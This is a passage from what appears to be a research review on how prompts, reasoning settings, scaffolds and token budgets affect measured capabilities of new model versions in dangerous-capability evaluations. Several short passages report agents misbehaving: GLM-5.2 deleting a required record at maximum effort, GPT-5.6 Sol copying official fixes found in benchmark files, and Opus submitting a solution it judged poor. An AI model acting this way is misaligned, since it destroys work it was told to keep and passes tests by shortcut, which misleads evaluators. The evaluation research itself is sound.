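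All these differences are small. The drop in few-shot gain between the GPT models is six tasks out of 195, or about 3 percentage points. The earlier study that Rudyk and colleagues partly replicated also tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks. It found a few-shot gain of 3.9 points, while Rudyk and colleagues found 1.3. That 2.6-point difference between two measurements of the same model is almost as large as the difference between the two GPT models.

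The models are also old. Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B has 7 billion, so size may explain the change in that pair. The study is decent evidence that a technique can become more or less useful between models, but a poor guide to how much.

### Rules and examples that backfire

Strict rules in a prompt may help one model but hold back a stronger one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three prompts on grade-school word problems. The first gave only the question, the second asked the model to think step by step, and the third combined step-by-step work with rules, such as not using outside common sense.

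On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the bare question, 93% with the step-by-step request and 97% with the rules. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00%, 96.36% and 94.00%, respectively. Khan found that the rules had stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but led GPT-5 to read ordinary English too literally. On one problem, GPT-5 treated "the same price" as ambiguous and gave no answer.

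The evidence that the rules lowered GPT-5's score is stronger than the evidence that they raised GPT-4o's. The four-point lead with GPT-4o was on 100 problems and could easily be luck, while the 2.36-point deficit with GPT-5 was on 1,317 problems and is almost three standard errors. That deficit is relative to the step-by-step request, and the rules tied with the bare question. The result needs repeating because Khan ran each prompt only once, and because the model name listed for GPT-5 includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

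Worked examples can lower scores even more. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of word problem. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the question and at most 74.2% when also given examples from the dataset. Its developer had published a score of 77.1%. Llama-3.1, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with the same kind of examples.

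Pushkin and colleagues then replaced the dataset's examples with Mathstral's own solutions, and the model's score recovered to 83.6%. The style of the examples therefore seems to have caused most of the drop. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that worked examples didn't improve the scores of recent models, including the Qwen2.5 series, but attributed this to the models tending to ignore the examples and follow the instructions.

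Scoring errors can make this effect look far larger. Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% after one example when the scoring program accepted only the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when Pushkin and colleagues asked the model to restate its final answer as a number.

### How often old prompts carry over

Recent models can also respond very differently to the same change to a prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, review the same 24 conference submissions. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 put 82% of the papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12% there. When Guo added to the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 moved to 92% and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%.

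That shift amounts to only two or three papers. Guo got a clearer result by replacing the client software's standing instructions with a single line, which lowered Opus 4.6 to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. Repeating the original test moved only one paper across the cutoff for each model, so the drop to 57% is unlikely to be chance. The ratings have no agreed right answer, so they don't measure ability, but they do show that a tester can't assume an edit will affect two versions of one product the same way.

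Several studies that moved prompts between different models found milder effects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned system prompts (standing instructions placed before the task) for each of 11 models, then used them on the other models. On 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, prompts tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% and left about 90% of answers unchanged.

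*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised the score on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. A prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.49% to 17.59%. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as any of the rewritten versions.

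The old prompt is therefore worth keeping as one candidate. But an average change near zero doesn't rule out a lower score in a particular evaluation, since about one in three chess transfers lowered the score.

### What developers tell users to change

Developers' guides for customers moving to a new version are a good place to look for faults in an old test. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises users to remove repeated instructions and examples and to simplify tool descriptions. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI gives few details of these tests and warns that results will vary. It recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests, but keeping any examples that correct a measured problem.

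The same guide suggests checking whether old requests to "be concise" still help, since GPT-5.6 already writes more briefly than GPT-5.5. Users no longer need to ask the model to think harder in its "pro" mode, which does more work before answering.

A new model version sometimes needs a longer prompt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and conflicting instructions in the files it reads may make it stop early. The guide therefore supplies extra prompt text instructing the model to make reasonable assumptions and finish the job. In an automated evaluation, nobody is there to answer the model's questions, so asking one can end the attempt as a failure.

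Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5 advises users to reconsider which instructions, tools and guardrails the model still needs. It also warns that people who test the model only on simpler work tend to underestimate its range. Google says most applications need few changes to move to the latest Gemini version, but adds that the necessary changes are hard to predict without testing.

A new model version can require different settings as well as different wording. GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts the "none" setting for reasoning, and when a GPT-6 model reasons, users have to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 returns an error if a user tries to switch its thinking off. Anthropic's later *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* includes a checklist of breaking changes. If every question in a test triggers such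 an error and the test program counts errors as wrong answers, a capable model will score zero.

A changed default is easy to miss because it produces no error. Google lowered the default thinking effort from high in Gemini 3 Flash Preview to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. A tester who never set the effort would run the old model at high and the new one at medium.

### Why a prompt stops working

One explanation is that newer models have learned in training to do what the old prompt asks for without being told. The score with the plain prompt should then rise to match the score with the old one, and the old prompt should do little harm. Pushkin and colleagues found something like this when they added "Let's think step by step" to the bare question. The phrase raised Llama's score by 14.1 points, since Llama often answered before reasoning, but raised Mathstral's and Qwen2.5's by only 2.3 each.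 To confirm the explanation, a tester has to know how much the model reasoned with the plain prompt.

A model may also follow instructions more strictly than its predecessor. A rule that the old version treated loosely, such as "use only the information given", can then prevent sensible inferences. Khan's examples fit this pattern, as does OpenAI's warning about conflicting instructions. The opposite change can also break a prompt. In June 2023, GPT-4 stopped following the request to show its steps and lost the gain that request had produced. In either case, the tester can remove the instructions one at a time and read the transcripts to see which ones matter.

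Examples in a prompt can lead a model to copy their length, layout or method when its own would work better. Pushkin and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they changed who wrote the examples and kept the rest of the set-up much the same. A tester can do the same by replacing the old prompt's examples with correct solutions from the new version.

A changed interface is the easiest cause to confirm. The tester should log each request's settings, errors and token count, then compare the logs for the two versions. If the new version produced a tenth as many tokens as the old one, or a fifth of its requests failed, the tester should fix the problem before drawing conclusions from the results.

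These causes can act together, and outsiders can't see how a commercial model was trained. Outsiders can still find a better prompt without knowing which causes were involved.

### From a lost gain to an underestimated danger

A prompt that has stopped helping may be redundant, in which case using it may not harm the test. The table gives an invented example in which a developer has set its capability threshold at 55%. The old model version scored 30% with the plain prompt and 50% with the old prompt, a gain of 20 points.

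| New version | Plain prompt | Old prompt | *D* in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt is redundant | 60% | 60% | −20 |
| Old prompt does harm | 60% | 45% | −35 |
| Neither prompt helps | 30% | 30% | −20 |

In the top row, either prompt shows that the model has crossed the threshold. In the middle row, a developer that used only the old prompt would report 45% and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. The bottom row has the same *D* as the top row, but here the new version may be worse at the task, or both prompts may fail to bring out what it can do, as perhaps happened with GPT-4 on happy numbers. The tester therefore has to look at the four scores as well as *D*.

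If the old prompt and the plain one score the same, the model may still be able to do better. In Khan's test, GPT-5 got 79 of 1,317 questions wrong with the strict rules and 79 wrong with the bare question. A tester who tried only those two prompts might have concluded that the rules were redundant and that 94% was the model's limit, but the step-by-step request reduced the wrong answers to 48.

The new version's scores matter most when deciding whether it is dangerous. Developers retire their models, so an outside evaluator may be unable to rerun the old version. The evaluator can still run the old and plain prompts on the new version to see whether the old prompt is lowering its scores, but can't check that the old prompt still works as it once did.

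If the new version scores above the threshold with the old prompt, the developer knows enough to act. If it doesn't, the evaluator should also try the plain prompt and several prompts written for the new version, based on its failed attempts and its developer's guide. The evaluator should then score the best prompt on held-out tasks. The old prompt's score is still worth publishing beside that result, so that readers can compare versions under the same conditions.

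None of these studies measured dangerous capabilities, so the effects may be larger or smaller for those. Relying on one inherited prompt is still risky, because the old prompt may not suit the new model on dangerous tasks either.

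## Establishing how much the model reasoned before it answered

A step-by-step prompt may stop helping because the new model version already reasons without it. A tester could check this by comparing scores with and without reasoning, but switching reasoning mode on or off no longer reliably separates the two. A model may write out its working even when the mode is off and the tester has asked for only the answer. When the mode is on, some models vary how much they reason between requests and may skip reasoning on simple ones.

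*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models still wrote out reasoning when their thinking mode was off or at its minimum. Their answers contained a reasoning step for about 5% of yes-or-no questions, 46% of multiple-choice questions and nearly all open-ended mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, switching the mode off mostly moved the reasoning into the answer.

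How much a model still reasons in "no-think" mode depends on its training. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports the effect of changing how a model was trained to switch between the two modes. On a set of mathematics problems, output length in "no-think" mode fell from 1,085 to 585, and occurrences of words such as "wait", which often accompany reasoning, fell from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy held up. Two model versions with the same setting may therefore differ greatly in how much they reason.

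### Requested answers and forced answers

Studies of chain-of-thought prompting usually measure its benefit against a direct answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model was free to reason even when asked for a direct answer.

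They then tested 36 models: 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones, and Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. The three main benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). A fourth, HotpotQA, has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. They held it back until they had finished the other analyses so that they could test their findings on it.

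In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt included "Let's think step by step." In the *requested baseline*, the prompt asked for only the final answer. The *forced baseline* used the same request, but the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. They allowed 64 on HotpotQA because some of its answers are long names. A model's gain is its chain-of-thought accuracy minus its accuracy in one of the baselines, averaged over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

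Ariel and colleagues counted an answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. The 29 open models gave long answers to 43% of the questions on each mathematics benchmark and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. With a stricter instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A judge model checked 2,525 requested answers for a reasoning step. It found one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short answers. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

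The reasoning raised scores. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. Ariel and colleagues also reworded the sentence that asked for the final answer, which changed how often some models answered at length. In 28 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, the share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points across the wordings. The accuracy of requested answers rose with that share in all 28, while that of forced answers stayed flat.

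Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. When asked for the answer alone, it answered 79% of 398 MATH-500 questions at length. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give only the answer. Because the model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, a tester who saw only the 2.7-point gain might wrongly conclude that written reasoning hardly matters to it.

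In about one in five pairs of models, switching the baseline also reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, the order flipped for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, so near-ties don't explain all the reversals. The choice of baseline may explain some of the conflicting claims about which models chain-of-thought helps. For instance, Khan's plain prompt gave GPT-5 only the question and left it free to reason, so the small gain from asking it to work step by step doesn't show how much GPT-5 relies on reasoning.

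### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

Let *w* be the share of requested answers that are long, *C* the accuracy with chain-of-thought and *F* the forced accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested accuracy is then *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and the gain over it is

*C* − [*wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

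For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, *w* is 0.79 and the gain over forced answers is 16.0 points, so the expected gain over requested answers is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The table gives the same calculation for the 100 questions per benchmark common to Qwen4-Max and the other models.

| Benchmark | Long answers (*w*) | Gain over forced answers | Expected gain over requested answers | Measured gain over requested answers |
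|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

On MATH-500, ranking the 29 open models by forced gain instead of requested gain changed the order of 84 of the 406 model pairs. The correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

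The correction failed on HotpotQA. Chain-of-thought raised the median model's score by only 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines were enough to change the order. Answer length was also a poor sign of reasoning, since only a fifth of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. The close match for HotpotQA in the table is weak evidence that the correction works, because with *w* at 1% there is almost nothing to correct.

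Ariel and colleagues concede that *w* is only an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, because starting a model's reply can change its answer in other ways. One Qwen model almost never wrote out its working on MATH-500, yet it scored 50.7% with forced answers and 36.2% with requested ones. Their main panel covered only smaller open models, and all four benchmarks were in English and used one answer format.

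Starting the model's reply for it doesn't reliably prevent reasoning unless the tester also cuts the reply short. When Lei and colleagues started the reply and let the model continue, some models reasoned inside the answer box, left the box empty, or gave an answer and then revised it.

Even a rough count of long answers helps explain why an old prompt has stopped working. Suppose the gain from a step-by-step prompt falls from 16 points to 3 between versions. If the share of long answers to the plain prompt has risen from near zero to 80%, the new version is probably reasoning without being asked. If answers are short with both prompts, as they were for GPT-4 in June 2023, the new version isn't following the request to reason, and its score may understate its ability.

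The count takes little effort. It needs no answer key, and on the mathematics benchmarks, counts from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full run. The tester should repeat it for each version, because a model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it gives long answers. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave long answers 41% of the time, while a Mistral model with 675 billion almost never did.

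### When an old test format suppresses reasoning

Some test formats show the model several example questions with answers but no reasoning before the real question. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before the request for a final answer on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points. With forced answers, where the models had no room to reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The likely explanation is that the examples helped a little, but the models lost more by no longer reasoning. The models whose share of long answers fell most also tended to be the ones that the examples helped under one baseline and hurt under the other, though the correlation was moderate (0.44).

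The 5.67-point drop is small compared with how much this format can lower a score. The median open model scored 28% on GSM8K when asked for the answer alone and 92% when told to think step by step. A tester who inherits five bare-answer examples from an earlier version and never asks for reasoning could therefore miss most of what the model can do. The problem would not be visible in the replies, which would be short and in the right format.

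Such examples can also raise a score. On BIG-Bench Hard, they added 21.72 points to requested accuracy under strict scoring but only 1.42 points when the scoring ignored format, so most of the gain came from teaching the models how to present an answer.

An instruction can suppress reasoning too. Lei and colleagues told models to give the final answer without any reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, this lowered average accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking mode was fully off. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed at around 85%. A tester who tries an answer-only instruction on yes-or-no questions could conclude that it is harmless and then underestimate the model by many points on tasks where it has to produce the answer itself.

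In both experiments, the models' reasoning modes were off or set to the minimum. A model that always reasons separately before it replies may be less affected by examples that show only answers, or by instructions to give only the answer, but neither team tested that.

Test software can also switch reasoning off by accident. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a Claude model that accepts forced tool use starts its response with the tool call and does no separate thinking first. A tester who forces the model to submit every answer through a tool, to simplify scoring, may therefore remove its reasoning. If the software changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the request runs without thinking and returns no error.

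### What current models allow

According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. Smaller models often still accept such requests. The table draws on the developers' guides, including Google's *Thinking*, and on the settings Ariel and colleagues used for Qwen4-Max.

| Model | Can the tester switch reasoning off? |
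|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the reply, and not at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest setting is "low" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, the lowest setting is "low" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not reliably, the lowest setting is "minimal" |
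| Qwen4-Max | Yes |

The "minimal" setting doesn't guarantee that thinking is off, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a guide in Japanese.

A forced baseline also requires an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply. Qwen4-Max's interface allows this, but Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 return an error when a tester tries it. With these two models, the tester can ask for a direct answer but can't force one, and the visible answer won't include any reasoning the model did first.

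Being unable to switch off a model's reasoning matters little for estimating its capability ceiling, because people trying to misuse the model have no reason to switch it off. It matters more for comparing versions. If the tester ran the old version without reasoning and the new one doesn't allow that, the best option is to rerun both at the same low effort setting, though "low" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each.

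The tester can't read a Claude model's raw reasoning either, because Anthropic returns only a summary or an empty field. Anthropic also warns that several recent models may refuse if asked to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. An old prompt that tells the model to write out all its thoughts might trigger such a refusal, which a scoring program could count as a wrong answer. Anthropic suggests reading the summaries instead.

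Testers can still use token counts to estimate how much a model reasoned. Anthropic bills for all the reasoning, including what it hides, so the gap between billed and visible tokens gives a rough measure. Google's interface reports the number of thinking tokens separately. If the count is near zero on a hard question, the tester should check the settings before attributing a poor result to the model.

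The new default in Gemini 3.5 Flash reduced the model's reasoning, but a new default can also switch reasoning off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 default to medium reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1 defaults to none.

Turning thinking on by default can also lower a score. Anthropic warns that a request that doesn't specify a thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Thinking counts towards the output limit, so a limit that suited the old version's short answers may cut the new one off before it answers.

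### Whether more effort raises the score

Too little reasoning can lower a model's score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6% in accuracy on short factual questions when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The models often couldn't finish reasoning within the smaller budget.

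Beyond that, extra reasoning often adds little on questions that depend on knowledge, because it can help a model combine facts it has learned but can't supply missing ones. In the same experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained 3–5% on a set of multi-step factual questions between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled in length.

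*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) showed that longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, using tasks designed to have that effect. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The paper does not show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy on ordinary tests.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on mathematics, science and agent tasks. Higher effort settings often raised the total score, but the models also failed some tasks that they had solved at a lower setting. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on tasks in a computer terminal, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at "high", so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

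That drop is weak evidence that the higher setting is worse. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. When they ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The results still show that the model can fail tasks in a single run at the highest setting that it is able to solve.

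A model can also fail a task at higher effort that it passes at lower effort. GLM-5.2 did this on one task when, at maximum effort, it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. Higher effort can also inflate a score. On a software benchmark whose files contained the official fixes, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". After Sun and colleagues removed the old history and restricted internet access, its score at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

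To estimate a ceiling, the tester should therefore try several effort levels on development tasks, check some transcripts for shortcuts, and run the best level on held-out tasks. If an attacker could easily recognise success, the tester can also fairly count a task as solved when the model succeeds at any level. Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest level and raising it after each verified failure solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest. But that method gives the model several attempts, so a fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts at the highest level.

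Higher effort also makes agent runs longer. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls as effort rose. A token budget chosen for low effort may therefore be used up before the model finishes a high-effort run.

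## Choosing the scaffold, the tools and the token budget

When a task takes many steps, the score depends on the prompt and the amount of reasoning, and also on which tools the tester lets the model use, how much of its earlier work it sees at each step and how long it may continue. Testers often carry these tools and limits over from the previous model version along with the prompt, and they can lower the new version's score just as an old prompt can.

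### How two scaffolds work

The simplest common scaffold, *ReAct*, only repeats the basic loop of command and output. At each step, it sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. If the task is to find out why a calendar program fails in leap years, the model might reason briefly and issue a command to run the program with the date 29 February. The scaffold then adds the output to the record and starts the next step.

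*Triframe* adds a round of advice and voting before every action. As METR describes it, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies each propose an action, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. In the calendar example, one copy might propose running the program, another reading its date function, and another rewriting that function immediately. If the copies comparing them prefer reading the function, the scaffold discards the other two proposals.

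The raters may catch a rash action before it does damage, but they use extra tokens. With one adviser, three proposers and two raters, each action would take six calls to the model instead of one.

Even ReAct uses more tokens per step as a run goes on, because the model rereads the whole record at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens, the model has read about *an*²/2 tokens after *n* steps. At 2,000 tokens per step, a budget of 8 million tokens allows about 89 steps and 32 million allows about 179, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the number of steps.

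By step 179 the record would be about 358,000 tokens long, which is more than some models can take in at once. Many scaffolds therefore use *compaction*, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Compaction also stops the cost per step from growing, but the summary may leave out something the model needs later.

### Where the scaffold made a large difference

The rise from 5% to 100% that Barnett and Thiergart describe comes from Project Naptime (2024), in which Google's security researchers reran part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. They gave GPT-4 Turbo tools for examining and running the program under test, so the model could try something and see the result. The model scored 71% on its first attempt, so 66 of the 95 points gained came from the new set-up and 29 from repeated attempts.

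*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a similar case from Pimpale and colleagues (2025). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. The two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the loop, the tools or extra attempts.

Starace's own experiment held more of the conditions fixed. It used GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models answered 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, three times each, with three scaffolds:

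- ReAct
- a three-role scaffold, with a planner, an actor that carries out each subtask and a rater that reviews progress
- a plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models.

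| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. If the faulty runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. That is probably too low, because the fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds and had nothing to do with the model's ability. The 28-point gap may be too high if the faults mostly affected harder-than-average questions. The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance, since each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst and can never be negative.

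The tools differed too. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Opus gained about the same amount over ReAct with either planning scaffold, and those two had the same tools, so the tools may explain much of the gain.

Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other avoids this problem. Switching from the three-role scaffold to the plan-first one hurt Haiku and may have helped Gemini. Haiku scored only 22.6% on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its three-role score. Gemini scored 86.0% on the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold and 75.2% with the three-role one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

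On the harder questions, the models made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with the three-role scaffold and 6 with the plan-first scaffold. In attempts where a tool call failed, they still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with the three-role scaffold and 51% with the plan-first scaffold. Starace suggests that a rater may notice the error, or that a written plan may still be usable after a step fails, but did not test either explanation.

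Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held for the easier questions but not for the harder ones. These results may not apply to current models, because Starace did not enable reasoning for any model. The planning scaffolds may have supplied some of the thinking that reasoning models now do by default.

### Where it made little difference

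METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. It mostly uses the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and some people suspected that commercial coding scaffolds would do much better. In February 2026, METR tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised their scaffold for their own models.

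METR compared the scaffolds by *bootstrapping*, or resampling the results at random many times and repeating the comparison each time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an exact tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, so Triframe was probably ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The test doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. METR used the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better. METR doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling could matter for a model close to a capability threshold.

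The transcripts suggest why a popular product may have no advantage in an automated test. GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run with Claude Code, Opus identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and can correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks run without human input.

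Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in scores. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 with three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks in a computer terminal. Each model's pass rate differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. All but the largest gap could be due to chance.

However, some scaffolds used up to forty times as many tokens per solved task as others. With a generous token budget, this affects only the cost of the test. With a tight budget, a scaffold that uses few tokens finishes while one that uses many runs out, and the tester may mistake this for a difference in ability. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way with both models. One often reached its turn limit, and another idled until time ran out. Similar failures across different models are therefore a sign that the scaffold is at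 fault.

Costs also vary widely outside coding. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that another comparison of agent set-ups found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

### Why the results differ

The gain depends heavily on what the starting scaffold lacks. Project Naptime gave the model a way to examine the program and test its ideas. METR's starting scaffolds already had working tools, let the model see the results of its actions and allowed millions of tokens, so a more elaborate scaffold had less to add.

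The effect of the scaffold also depends on how hard the task is. Opus could answer most of the easier GAIA questions with any of the scaffolds, but the scaffold and tools could make more of a difference on the harder ones. A tester who compares scaffolds only on easy practice tasks may conclude that the choice doesn't matter and then use a poor one on the hard tasks.

The scaffold also has to suit the model. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, and Triframe's developer now considers it suited to reasoning models in general. But METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, even though both models can reason at length. METR's main measurements used the better-suited scaffold for each. A team that used the same scaffold for both would probably have underestimated one of them.

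Testers rarely spend equal effort on every model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and did lighter elicitation for the rest. METR rightly treats its estimates as reasonable lower bounds, but the bounds may be looser for some models than for others.

Starace also cites Ndzomga (2026), who tested 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations across eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking helps someone choosing between models, but it is less useful for assessing dangerous capabilities, because a developer compares those scores with a fixed threshold.

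### Choosing the scaffold and tools for a new version

The tester should choose the tools first, because no arrangement of advisers and raters can make up for a missing tool. The model should have tools for whatever an expert would do in the same task, such as running the program, searching the documentation and looking at the output. The tester should also include tools that potential misusers could easily add, such as free security software in a hacking evaluation.

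Tools help most when they let the model check its own work. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), observes that gains from longer runs seem strongest in coding, hacking and mathematics, where an agent can test an answer and recover from a mistake. A model that can't run the program it is writing benefits less from extra time.

Next, the tester should run the new version on tuning tasks with a simple loop and with at least one scaffold built differently, such as Triframe. The developer's own scaffold is a good third choice, but the tester may need to tell the model that no user is present and that it should keep working until the task is done. All the scaffolds should offer the same tools, so that any difference in results comes from the loop.

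If the scaffolds give similar scores on hard tasks, the tester can keep the cheapest and spend the savings on longer runs. If they differ by ten points or more, and the gap is too large to be luck, the weaker scaffold is limiting the model's score and the stronger one may be too. It is then worth trying more designs before scoring the best one on held-out tasks.

The candidates should still include the scaffold that worked best for the old version. The four-score comparison for old prompts also works for old scaffolds, with the simple loop replacing the plain prompt.

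### How much a larger budget adds

A tester also needs to recheck the old token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Older models had usually stopped improving early in a run, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

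AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, then

*S*(*B*) = *S*(*B*₀) + *g* × log₁₀(*B*/*B*₀),

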